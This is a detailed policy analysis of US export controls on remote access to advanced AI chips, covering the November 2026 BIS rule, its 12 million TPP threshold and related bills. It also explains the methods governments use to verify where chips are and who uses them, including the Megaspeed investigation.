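By May 2026, the Huang foundation had bought $108.3 million of CoreWeave computing time to donate and was still buying more, according to The Manila Times' *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* (2026). The purchases also helped CoreWeave, a business partner of Nvidia. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in the company in January 2026, and had agreed in 2025 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to customers.

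Nvidia planned to offer free engineering help to some recipients. If any of them were outside the United States, this help could raise more export questions than the GPUs. Under the 2009 opinion, unpublished technical advice on using a computing service is technology subject to the EAR, although it does not necessarily need a licence.

Another programme supports African non-profits. In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava Technologies, a company headquartered in Britain with data centres in Africa, would provide computing capacity to several of the foundation's grantees, including Digital Green, which runs an AI adviser for small farmers, and Jacaranda Health, which uses AI to send health information to mothers in Kenya. The announcement gave no amount and did not say that the time would be free, so it may have been discounted instead. The computing runs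 on Nvidia chips that stay in Cassava's data centres.

The grantees work in eight countries, including Zimbabwe, which was in the same US group of arms-embargoed countries as China. A foundation would have needed a licence to put an H100 in an office in Harare, which BIS would probably have refused. Staff in that office could log in to an H100 elsewhere in Africa without a licence. The gap in the rules helped a kind of user that the controls were never meant to stop, which is a reason not to close it completely.

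An owner who gives away computing time keeps more control than one who gives away hardware, because they can limit or close the recipient's account, even during a run. A donor who has shipped servers can rely only on the gift agreement and the law. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the donor has to find the servers and persuade someone to return them.

This control has limits. In 2008, BIS's enquirer said that a cloud provider could not see which application a customer was running. A provider can usually tell how hard its chips are working, but this alone doesn't show whether a customer is training a medical model or a military one. The provider also can't take back what the customer has already downloaded. If it closes an account after 80 days of a 90-day run, the customer may still have a recent checkpoint and could finish the model elsewhere.

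The donor and the owner of the machines may also be different parties. The Huang foundation pays for the computing time, but CoreWeave runs the machines and would have to cut off a user who broke the rules. A commercial provider may hesitate to do this. Aolani, for example, would be reluctant to close the account of a customer for which it had bought $2.5 billion of hardware.

Donating computing time can cost more than donating chips. At $2.50 an hour per chip, three years on 800 H100s would cost about $53 million, more than twice the $24 million assumed price of the chips. That also covers power, cooling and repairs, which the university would have to pay for if it were given the chips. For less than about 16 months of continuous use, renting the chips costs the donor less than buying them.

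### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give the Commerce Department explicit power over rentals. The House passed a first version of the *Remote Access Security Act* in 2024. The bill reached the Senate Banking Committee that September, but the Senate did not pass it before the session ended.

Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced a new version in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and nobody spoke against it when the House debated it on 12 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Bill Huizenga of Michigan argued, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, supported the bill partly because the Trump administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The House passed the bill the same day by 369 votes to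 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. That law covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

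The bill would therefore not ban any rentals by itself. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as prohibiting foreign entities from gaining remote access to controlled items without a licence, but the prohibition would apply only where the Secretary had found a serious risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers from this condition that some cloud services might not be affected. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

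The bill that the House passed covers any foreign person and any item under American export jurisdiction, so a future Secretary could in principle use it to regulate a French company's access to encryption software. Michael Baumgartner of Washington, who supported the bill, told the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text has no such list. Civil liability could also extend to negligent access, although the bill would not lower the standard for criminal cases.

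BIS issued its November 2026 rule without this power, using existing law to control the chips going into a data centre. This approach is less useful for chips that never leave the United States, because a foreign customer can log in to them without anyone exporting them. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate that access directly.

The bill has made little progress on its own in the Senate. David McCormick of Pennsylvania had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, according to WTFVote's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, and both bills went to the Banking Committee. PolicySoup's tracking page of the same title still listed the House bill in that committee in August 2026.

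In June, two members of the House proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Some providers would probably do so, but a company that makes most of its money from one Chinese customer would have little reason to.

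The defence bill offered supporters of tighter controls a faster route, because Congress passes one every year. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip-export bills to it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text came out five days later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

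According to McGuire, the defence bill goes further than Lawler's, which would only allow the department to act. The defence bill would also make it harder for a later administration to drop the policy, the way the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. Neither chamber had voted on the defence bill when its text came out on 8 December.

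## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 require?

The remote-access rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The requirement is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, which took effect on 19 November 2026. In the same document, BIS imposed the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries and repealed the Diffusion Rule.

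Section 744.24 restricts remote access by controlling the chips. The company that ships them must get a licence, or the data centre must if it later takes on Chinese customers. A customer in Beijing does not have to apply for one, and it can still rent any number of chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24.

### Which chips and customers count

According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" items, together with their software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It includes the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by choosing chips just below the main limit.

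The customers are entities that meet the headquarters test for Macau or any country in group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Read literally, the test also covers the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker, because the subsidiary itself is headquartered in China.

BIS describes the restricted service as "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" such an entity. These few words cover several common arrangements:

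- A Beijing company rents servers from a Malaysian operator and logs in to them. This is direct access.
- A cloud company in Singapore rents the servers and resells the time to the Beijing company. The Malaysian operator is now providing indirect access, so it has to ask its reseller who the real customers are.
- A contractor in Singapore trains a model on the servers and hands the weights to the Beijing company, which never has an account. The computing power is still "for" that company.

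BIS requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to these customers, whatever the size of the shipment. The wording isn't limited to the chips those customers will use, so an operator that already serves ByteDance on that scale would apparently need a licence for one more server, even if it planned to rent that server to a bank in Kuala Lumpur. Partly for this reason, operators with many customers may want to keep their Chinese business at separate sites.

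BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for chips that Chinese companies install abroad themselves. If a Malaysian operator applied to install 36,000 B200s and rent them to ByteDance, BIS would consider the application without presuming denial. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, but Chinese companies still have a legal advantage if they rent chips abroad instead of owning them.

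### What the sender has to know

A sender needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under the EAR includes being aware that such use is highly probable.

Suppose a new operator in Singapore orders 36,000 GPUs. It has no other large customers, and newspapers have reported that a Chinese company will rent the whole cluster. The seller could hardly claim not to know about the rental, even if it hasn't seen the contract. An order from a telecoms company with thousands of local customers is much less suspicious, but the seller still has to ask who will use the chips.

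Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that whether a sender is at fault depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If an exporter ships chips to Japan in January and the Japanese operator signs its first Chinese customer in June, the exporter is not at fault unless it had reason to expect this.

Whose knowledge counts is less clear when several companies handle the chips. BIS's explanation says only "when there is 'knowledge'". Morrison Foerster refers to the knowledge of the exporter, reexporter or transferor, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that "a party" must have it. If a server maker in Taiwan sells to a distributor, and only the distributor knows that the final customer is Chinese, the server maker has done nothing wrong on the narrower reading. It might have a problem on the broader one, which would give it a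 strong reason to question distributors closely.

BIS also requires overseas data centres that serve companies from the restricted countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Previously, the 2009 opinion allowed most of these data centres not to ask who their end users were.

### Linked data centres

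BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers" so that an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites whose networks let them operate as one, by pooling resources, shifting work between them and keeping copies of the same data. The links can be purely digital, so the sites don't have to be near one another.

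For example, an operator might give a Beijing company 400 H100s at one Japanese site and 400 at another. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator's next chips need a licence.

Most large cloud companies link their data centres in this way so that they can move work elsewhere when a site fails. An operator with ten sites and a few Chinese customers at each could therefore exceed the threshold without renting a large cluster to anyone. It's also unclear whether the operator has to count different customers together, because BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its explanation. A careful operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise.

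Low-communication training is a harder case. With methods such as DiLoCo, a customer could train one model at data centres that belong to unrelated companies and are connected only by the customer's own software. The sites would be sharing work through digital links, but they would not be operating as one in the usual sense. Each operator might see only a modest rental and might not know about the others. BIS could clarify in the final rule how it treats such cases, but a definition broad enough to cover them would be difficult for an operator to apply.

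### When the use changes after delivery

A data centre can change its customers much more easily than its chips. If the licence requirement applied only on the day of delivery, an operator could import chips for a local customer and later rent them to a Chinese one.

BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, as it did in its May 2025 statement on training military models. Section 744.24 also covers commercial work. It applies to running models as well as training them, since BIS says it wants to control computing power that can be used for "training or running" them.

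Suppose a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them all to Japanese companies. In March 2027, a Beijing company asks to rent 1,000 of them. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence before it provides the service, even though the chips won't move. It would also need a licence if an existing Chinese customer renting 700 chips wanted another 100.

As worded, the rule might be triggered by a takeover. If a Chinese company bought one of the operator's Japanese customers, the customer's ultimate parent would then be in China, even though the rental contract hadn't changed. The operator would need to notice this, so checking customers only when they open an account won't be enough.

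BIS places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". At a small company, these may all be the same party. But an investment fund can own the chips while one company runs the building and another sells the computing time. The three would be wise to agree in their contracts who will apply for the licence, because BIS could hold any of them responsible if they get this wrong.

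### Foreign-made equipment with American parts

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product can normally fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%.

Section 744.24 has no such minimum. Suppose a Japanese firm builds a data centre inside shipping containers and sells it for $10 million, of which $2 million is for American chips. Under the usual rule, the firm could sell it without American permission because the American share is only 20%. Now the firm needs a licence if it knows the containers will supply Chinese companies above the threshold.

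Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because BIS looks through the finished product to the chips inside. It matters less for an ordinary GPU server, since the chips account for most of the price and would exceed the limit anyway. The provision applies specifically to chips of American origin. BIS regulates the many AI chips made in Taiwan through separate rules on foreign-made products.

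### Recommendation systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media app. It says they don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

This exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies with foreign users. ByteDance, for example, chooses the next video for people in dozens of countries, and it makes sense to do that on servers near them. Without the exemption, BIS would have had to license much of the ordinary foreign business of Chinese apps and shopping sites.

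The exemption is hard to apply because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. GPUs that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night. Companies have also started to build recommendation systems from the same sort of neural network that underlies chatbots, so the two kinds of system have become more alike. Data-centre operators usually can't see what their chips are working on, so they will probably have to rely on a promise in the contract and look into anything that doesn't fit it, such as a customer suddenly wanting all its servers joined by the fastest available network.

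### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator that spent December collecting information about its customers would leave BIS only a few weeks to decide.

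BIS says that these data centres will "face future export restrictions" if they miss the deadline, but does not say that they must switch off the servers. This is probably because its powers are limited. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips hasn't exported or transferred anything, so BIS has little to punish directly. It can, however, make it hard for the operator to buy more chips, for example by putting it on the Entity List.

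That threat is less frightening to an operator with one Chinese customer, a new cluster and no plans to expand. Such an operator might run its chips until they wear out, though it would have trouble getting them repaired or replaced.

Qualifying shipments of chips that were already en route have a shorter period of 30 days, subject to conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Free computing time and donated chips

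Section 744.24 appears to cover free computing time on the same terms as rented time, because BIS refers to data centres that "provide" access or "supply" computing power and does not mention payment. Its use of "entity" suggests that a Chinese university would count, although it writes "companies" elsewhere.

Suppose an American foundation pays a Japanese data centre to give a university in Shanghai free use of 800 H100s. The foundation hasn't exported any chips and doesn't need a licence under § 744.24. The data centre does need one, either to import new chips for this purpose or to change the use of chips it already has. It would probably ask the foundation for information about the university, and might decide that the gift was not worth the trouble.

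Few GPU donations reach the threshold. Nvidia's grant programme lets a researcher use at most eight H100s at once, which is about 1% of the threshold. So a small charity in Zimbabwe can still log in to a few GPUs in another African country.

A chip donor has to consider the whole data centre, not just the gift. A foundation might give 50 servers with 400 H100s to a university that already has 400. The gift is only 6.3 million TPP, but the foundation needs a licence if it knows in advance that the university will let Chinese companies use all 800 chips, which provide 12.7 million. If the university takes on those customers only after receiving the chips, it has to get the licence itself. It doesn't matter that the chips were free or arrived before the rule existed.

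The table gives examples for chips in Texas and in Japan, which is not a restricted destination. In each example, the data centre's owner has no Chinese parent, everyone knows who the customer is, and the service begins after 19 November 2026.

| Service | Computing power | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company rents 700 H100s in Japan | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| A Beijing company rents 800 H100s in Japan | 12.7 million TPP | Yes |
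| A Beijing company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites in Japan | 12.7 million TPP | Yes |
| A Shanghai university receives free time on 800 H100s in Japan | 12.7 million TPP | Yes |
| A Beijing company uses 800 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | 12.7 million TPP | No |
| A Beijing company rents 800 H100s in Texas | 12.7 million TPP | No |

### What 12 million TPP can do

To compare a service with the threshold, an operator multiplies the number of chips of each type by their TPP and adds up the results:

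Total TPP = (number of chips of type 1 × TPP of type 1) + (number of chips of type 2 × TPP of type 2) + …

The table below shows how many chips of a single type it takes to exceed 12 million.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

A cluster of this size can train a serious model. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do the same arithmetic as H100s. With 758 H100s, that would take:

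2,788,000 ÷ 758 = about 3,678 hours, or 153 days

The run would cost about $7 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used more chips and needed roughly two months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the earlier experiments from which its engineers learned how to train the model, and a company without that experience would need considerably more computing time.

The Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200s has 108 times the threshold computing power. If its owner could split training perfectly across all those chips, the V3 run would take about a day and a half.

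TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not how much it computes in total. A company that rented 800 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold, even though it would use only 19,200 GPU-hours. A company that rented 700 H100s for five years would stay below it and use more than 30 million GPU-hours, enough for 11 runs like V3. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so it doesn't cap the total a customer can rent from unrelated operators.

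### Is the threshold in the right place?

Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites to be key issues on which companies should comment. BIS says it wants to cover computing power at a level suitable for training or running advanced models.

A lower threshold would be easier to defend if the goal is to prevent Chinese companies from training any strong model abroad. V3 was among the best open models when it came out, and 758 H100s could reproduce it in five months. Training methods also keep improving, so the same chips will produce a better model each year.

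But V3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. At peak 8-bit speed, a service at the threshold would take more than two years to do 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The largest data centres have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly 400 times the threshold. A Chinese company that wants to compete with the leading American models needs a cluster far above the threshold, and its supplier now has to ask for permission.

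A much lower threshold would also cover many customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. A Chinese bank or carmaker that runs a chatbot for its foreign customers might need a few dozen GPUs. Data-centre operators in allied countries would bear most of the cost of checking such users, and BIS would have to review the applications.

If BIS keeps the threshold at 12 million TPP, the rule will become stricter as hardware improves. Reaching that total took about 2,400 of Nvidia's best chips in 2020 and takes 334 B200s now. Eventually a single rack could exceed it. BIS updated its chip thresholds when they stopped working well, and it will probably have to update this one too.

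The threshold looks reasonable for stopping large training runs but too high to stop smaller ones that are still useful. More seriously, it doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A second limit on total GPU-hours would address that, although operators would need to keep more detailed records.

### Did earlier rentals need licences?

The rule also takes a position on the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes its statements on these earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". If the deployments were unlawful, the maximum civil penalty would be twice the value of the transaction, or about $5 billion for a $2.5 billion cluster.

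In its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, BIS said that a licence was already required when chips were "for entities headquartered in" China and the other restricted countries. It repeated this in November as a description of existing law. The scope of this requirement depends largely on how broadly "for" is read. If a Malaysian operator buys 36,000 GPUs because ByteDance has agreed to rent them all, one could reasonably say that the chips are for ByteDance.

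The operators' best reply is the 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. It gave them good reason for 17 years to think that providing computing time was outside the EAR. BIS also says in the November document it is establishing "new restrictions" on data centres. If chips for a Chinese renter had always needed a licence, much of § 744.24 would have been unnecessary.

BIS could answer that the 2009 opinion covered the service, not the chips, and did not allow anyone to ship a computer to a foreign data centre without considering who would use it. This distinction is fair, and it would help BIS if the operator were little more than a front for one Chinese company. It is much less convincing when an ordinary cloud provider with many customers clearly bought the chips for its own business.

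The May guidance let bona fide operators keep using chips already in place "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The November rule may end that permission for data centres above the threshold. It gives them 90 days to get a licence for future use, but a licence would not necessarily excuse the original purchase.

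### Who wrote the rule?

In its press release, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had directed the work and written the rule's text. Agencies often comment on one another's export rules before publication, but it is unusual for the issuing agency to say that others wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

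The announcement came during a public argument between the Treasury and Commerce Departments. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed also provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. ABC News reported that President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied the same day, in a joint statement, that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

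Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finishing a remote-access rule of its own. The published rule may have replaced that draft or reused parts of it. The press release doesn't show how much of the final text BIS's own staff wrote.

Who wrote the rule probably doesn't affect whether it is valid. BIS issued it under its own name, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export rules from most of the procedures that other federal agencies must follow and shields them from most court challenges. A company would have little chance of overturning the rule solely because of the Treasury's role.

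BIS's licensing officers will have to decide what "linked" or "indirect" means in hundreds of cases, and companies will ask them for advice. If the people who chose those words work in other departments, the answers may come slowly or change later.

### Responses since publication

The day after the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The timing was awkward for Trump, who had left for Asia the day BIS released the rule and expected to meet Xi Jinping there.

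BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before operators of existing services need licences. If BIS agrees to change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres, it will have to act quickly for the change to help those operators.

The most important response in Congress is the defence bill whose text came out on 8 December. Depending on the final wording, its licence requirement for remote access could also cover chips inside the United States, which § 744.24 cannot cover.

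Senators have other proposals that would affect how the rule works. ABC News lists bills that would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The tracking proposal is the most relevant to remote access, although officials who know where a chip is still won't know who has logged in to it.

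## How do governments check where the chips are and who uses them?

Governments mostly rely on companies to tell them where chips are and who uses them. Sellers screen their customers, exporters declare what they ship, and data-centre operators record who has an account. Officials compare these records and visit some sites, but the records contain less information about gifts than about sales. Officials have no routine way to see where a chip is or who has logged in to it. Congress is considering a bill that could require AI chips to send a signal that officials could use to estimate the chips' location.

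### Customer screening

A seller starts by comparing the names of the buyer, its directors and its shareholders with the US government's lists of restricted parties. Software does this in seconds, but it flags only companies that officials already know about. A newly founded company will usually pass, whoever controls it.

Finding a buyer's owners takes longer, because the seller needs to know where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and company registers in many countries name only the immediate shareholders. The seller often has to ask the buyer, then check the answer against accounts, news reports and commercial databases.

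In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a data-centre operator and another owned 25%, the restrictions would apply to the operator too. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, the Entity List's restrictions apply to a subsidiary only if BIS names it on the list.

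Sellers can also check whether a buyer has enough power to run the chips it orders. A cluster of 36,000 B200s fills about 500 racks, each drawing roughly 120 kilowatts, so the building needs about 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer would struggle to fake a power supply of that size, because the local grid company has to provide it. In 2025, BIS told sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't show that it has the infrastructure for the chips it orders.

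The company that designed the chips often doesn't deal with the final buyer. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to server makers, which sell the servers to data-centre operators, sometimes through a distributor. Each company knows its own customer best, so investigators may need records from all of them. Relying on these companies to screen buyers has a weakness, because they all earn money if the sale goes ahead.

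In January 2025 BIS introduced a due diligence rule that applies before chips are made, requiring factories to look into the companies whose designs they manufacture. BIS approves some designers individually, while others count as "authorised" if they meet set criteria. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, since 13 April 2026 a designer can keep authorised status for only 180 days after applying for approval. Factories must also send BIS quarterly reports on their work for authorised designers. The rule makes it harder for a restricted company to have its own chips made in Taiwan, but it doesn't help trace finished Nvidia GPUs.

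### Customs declarations

An exporter tells customs what is in a shipment, what it is worth, where it is going and who will receive it. For a controlled chip, an American exporter also gives the classification number and any licence number. BIS can search these records for odd patterns, such as a small new company receiving thousands of servers.

Customs officers open few boxes, so a declaration is mainly evidence of what the exporter claimed. It can also be too vague to identify AI servers, because the six-digit product codes that most countries share don't separate them from other computers. American customs may have no declaration for a server that a factory in Taiwan ships directly to Malaysia.

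Singapore's police ran into these problems in an investigation that began in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what companies had declared. They could not find out from Singapore's own paperwork, so they had to ask for records from the United States and from the places the servers might have reached.

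### Site visits

BIS calls a visit to a buyer an end-use check. Before deciding on a licence, officials can visit to see whether the buyer is a real business with a suitable site. After delivery, they can visit to look for the goods, which is called a post-shipment verification. BIS has only a few officers abroad for this work, and its checks, more than a thousand in a typical recent year, cover everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The host government also has to agree, since American officials have no authority to search a building in another country.

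Inspectors do not need to see every chip. Suppose a data centre has received 1,250 servers. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery records and asks to see those servers. If 5% of all the servers have gone, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^60 = about 95%

If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%. The inspector should work from the seller's records, because the data centre's own list might leave out some of the chips it received.

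A good inspection shows where the servers were that day, but someone could move them a week later. It also reveals little about who uses them, since a company in Beijing could rent the whole building without moving any servers.

### Records of cloud customers

An operator knows which accounts have used its machines, who paid, how many chips each customer had and for how long. It can also see the network addresses customers log in from, though an address is weak evidence of who is using the account.

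The operator knows much less about its customers' customers. If it rents 100 servers to a reseller in Singapore, its records may contain only one Singaporean account. The November rule also covers indirect access, so operators will probably start requiring resellers by contract to share their customer lists.

BIS does not receive most of these records automatically. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. BIS can require a foreign operator to keep records or allow inspections as a condition of a licence. An operator that doesn't need a licence may cooperate only because it wants to keep buying chips.

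### Measuring how far away a chip is

Engineers can put a limit on a chip's distance by measuring how quickly it answers a signal, because no signal travels faster than light. They need a trustworthy server in a known place and a chip with a secret digital key built in. The check has three steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the result.
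3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and records how long the answer took.

The limit is then:

Distance ≤ c × (t − p) ÷ 2

Here t is the total time, p is the time the chip spent signing, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by 2 accounts for the signal travelling both ways. If nobody knows p exactly, setting it to zero is safe because that only makes the limit looser.

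Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer in 8 milliseconds from a GPU that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. The GPU must be within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so the GPU is not there or on the Chinese mainland, but it could still be in Jakarta. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, got an answer in 1 millisecond, the GPU would have to be within 150 kilometres of that server.

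These limits are generous because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely take the shortest route. An investigator who assumes that the signal went by fibre could reduce the first limit from 1,200 kilometres to 800.

Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so its response time sets a maximum distance. An answer in 26 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,900 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Guangzhou. This would not prove smuggling, but officials might repeat the test or arrange a visit.

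Timing a chip's replies to a server is less useful for checking its location close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out a move to China only if the chip answered in about a millisecond. The method also requires that the chip is online and that its key stays inside it. A chip that stops answering may have broken down, or its owner may keep it offline for security reasons.

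### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. As drafted, it would allow inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Company statements would add little to what BIS can already get. Of the three, only signals could give officials frequent evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word.

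The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia had been more confident in private. He recalled that when he discussed technical safeguards with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

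Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence. But the basic method is simple, and the H100 and later Nvidia data-centre GPUs already contain a key that can prove their identity. The difficulties are mostly practical. Someone would have to run enough trusted servers near the data centres, keep the check working on millions of chips and deal with false alarms. The association has a fair point that a system like this needs testing with owners who don't want to cooperate.

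Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, optional software that data-centre operators can use to monitor their GPUs. MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about the software in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). By mid-November, Nvidia had still not publicly confirmed that it had the technology the bill would require. Monitoring software could help an honest operator notice missing servers, but optional software is of little use against an operator that chooses not to install it.

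Some customers may dislike any form of tracking. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that the H20 had location-tracking and remote shut-off features, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. A timing check needs neither satellite positioning nor a shut-off switch, but that may not reassure foreign buyers much.

In November 2026 Congress was considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott agreed to add three in December, so the Chip Security Act was probably among them.

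### The Megaspeed investigation

American officials used several of these checks on Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 160,000 GPUs.

On 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short account of the case:

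- **2024:** Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion and began investigating possible export violations.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
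- **After the visit:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not say that Megaspeed had broken the law. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) had found no report of criminal charges against the company.

Megaspeed said it took its export obligations "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with the American authorities. It has hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs. The count could help establish whether any are missing, but officials will probably want to check it themselves because Megaspeed is paying for it.

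The June 2025 visit may not have settled much. The Americans described it as an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs called it a "voluntary" post-shipment check. Neither government has said what the agents found or whether they counted any chips. The servers that Singapore's police were trying to trace had already gone to Malaysia, so the agents could not have found them at an office in Singapore.

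The two governments had also been investigating Megaspeed separately for about four months. Singapore's police and customs began in February 2025, and the ministry said it first learned of American interest in the company from the visit.

Singapore's police interviewed Huang on the day of the visit and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that she had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed. They returned her passport with a warning, and Singapore barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

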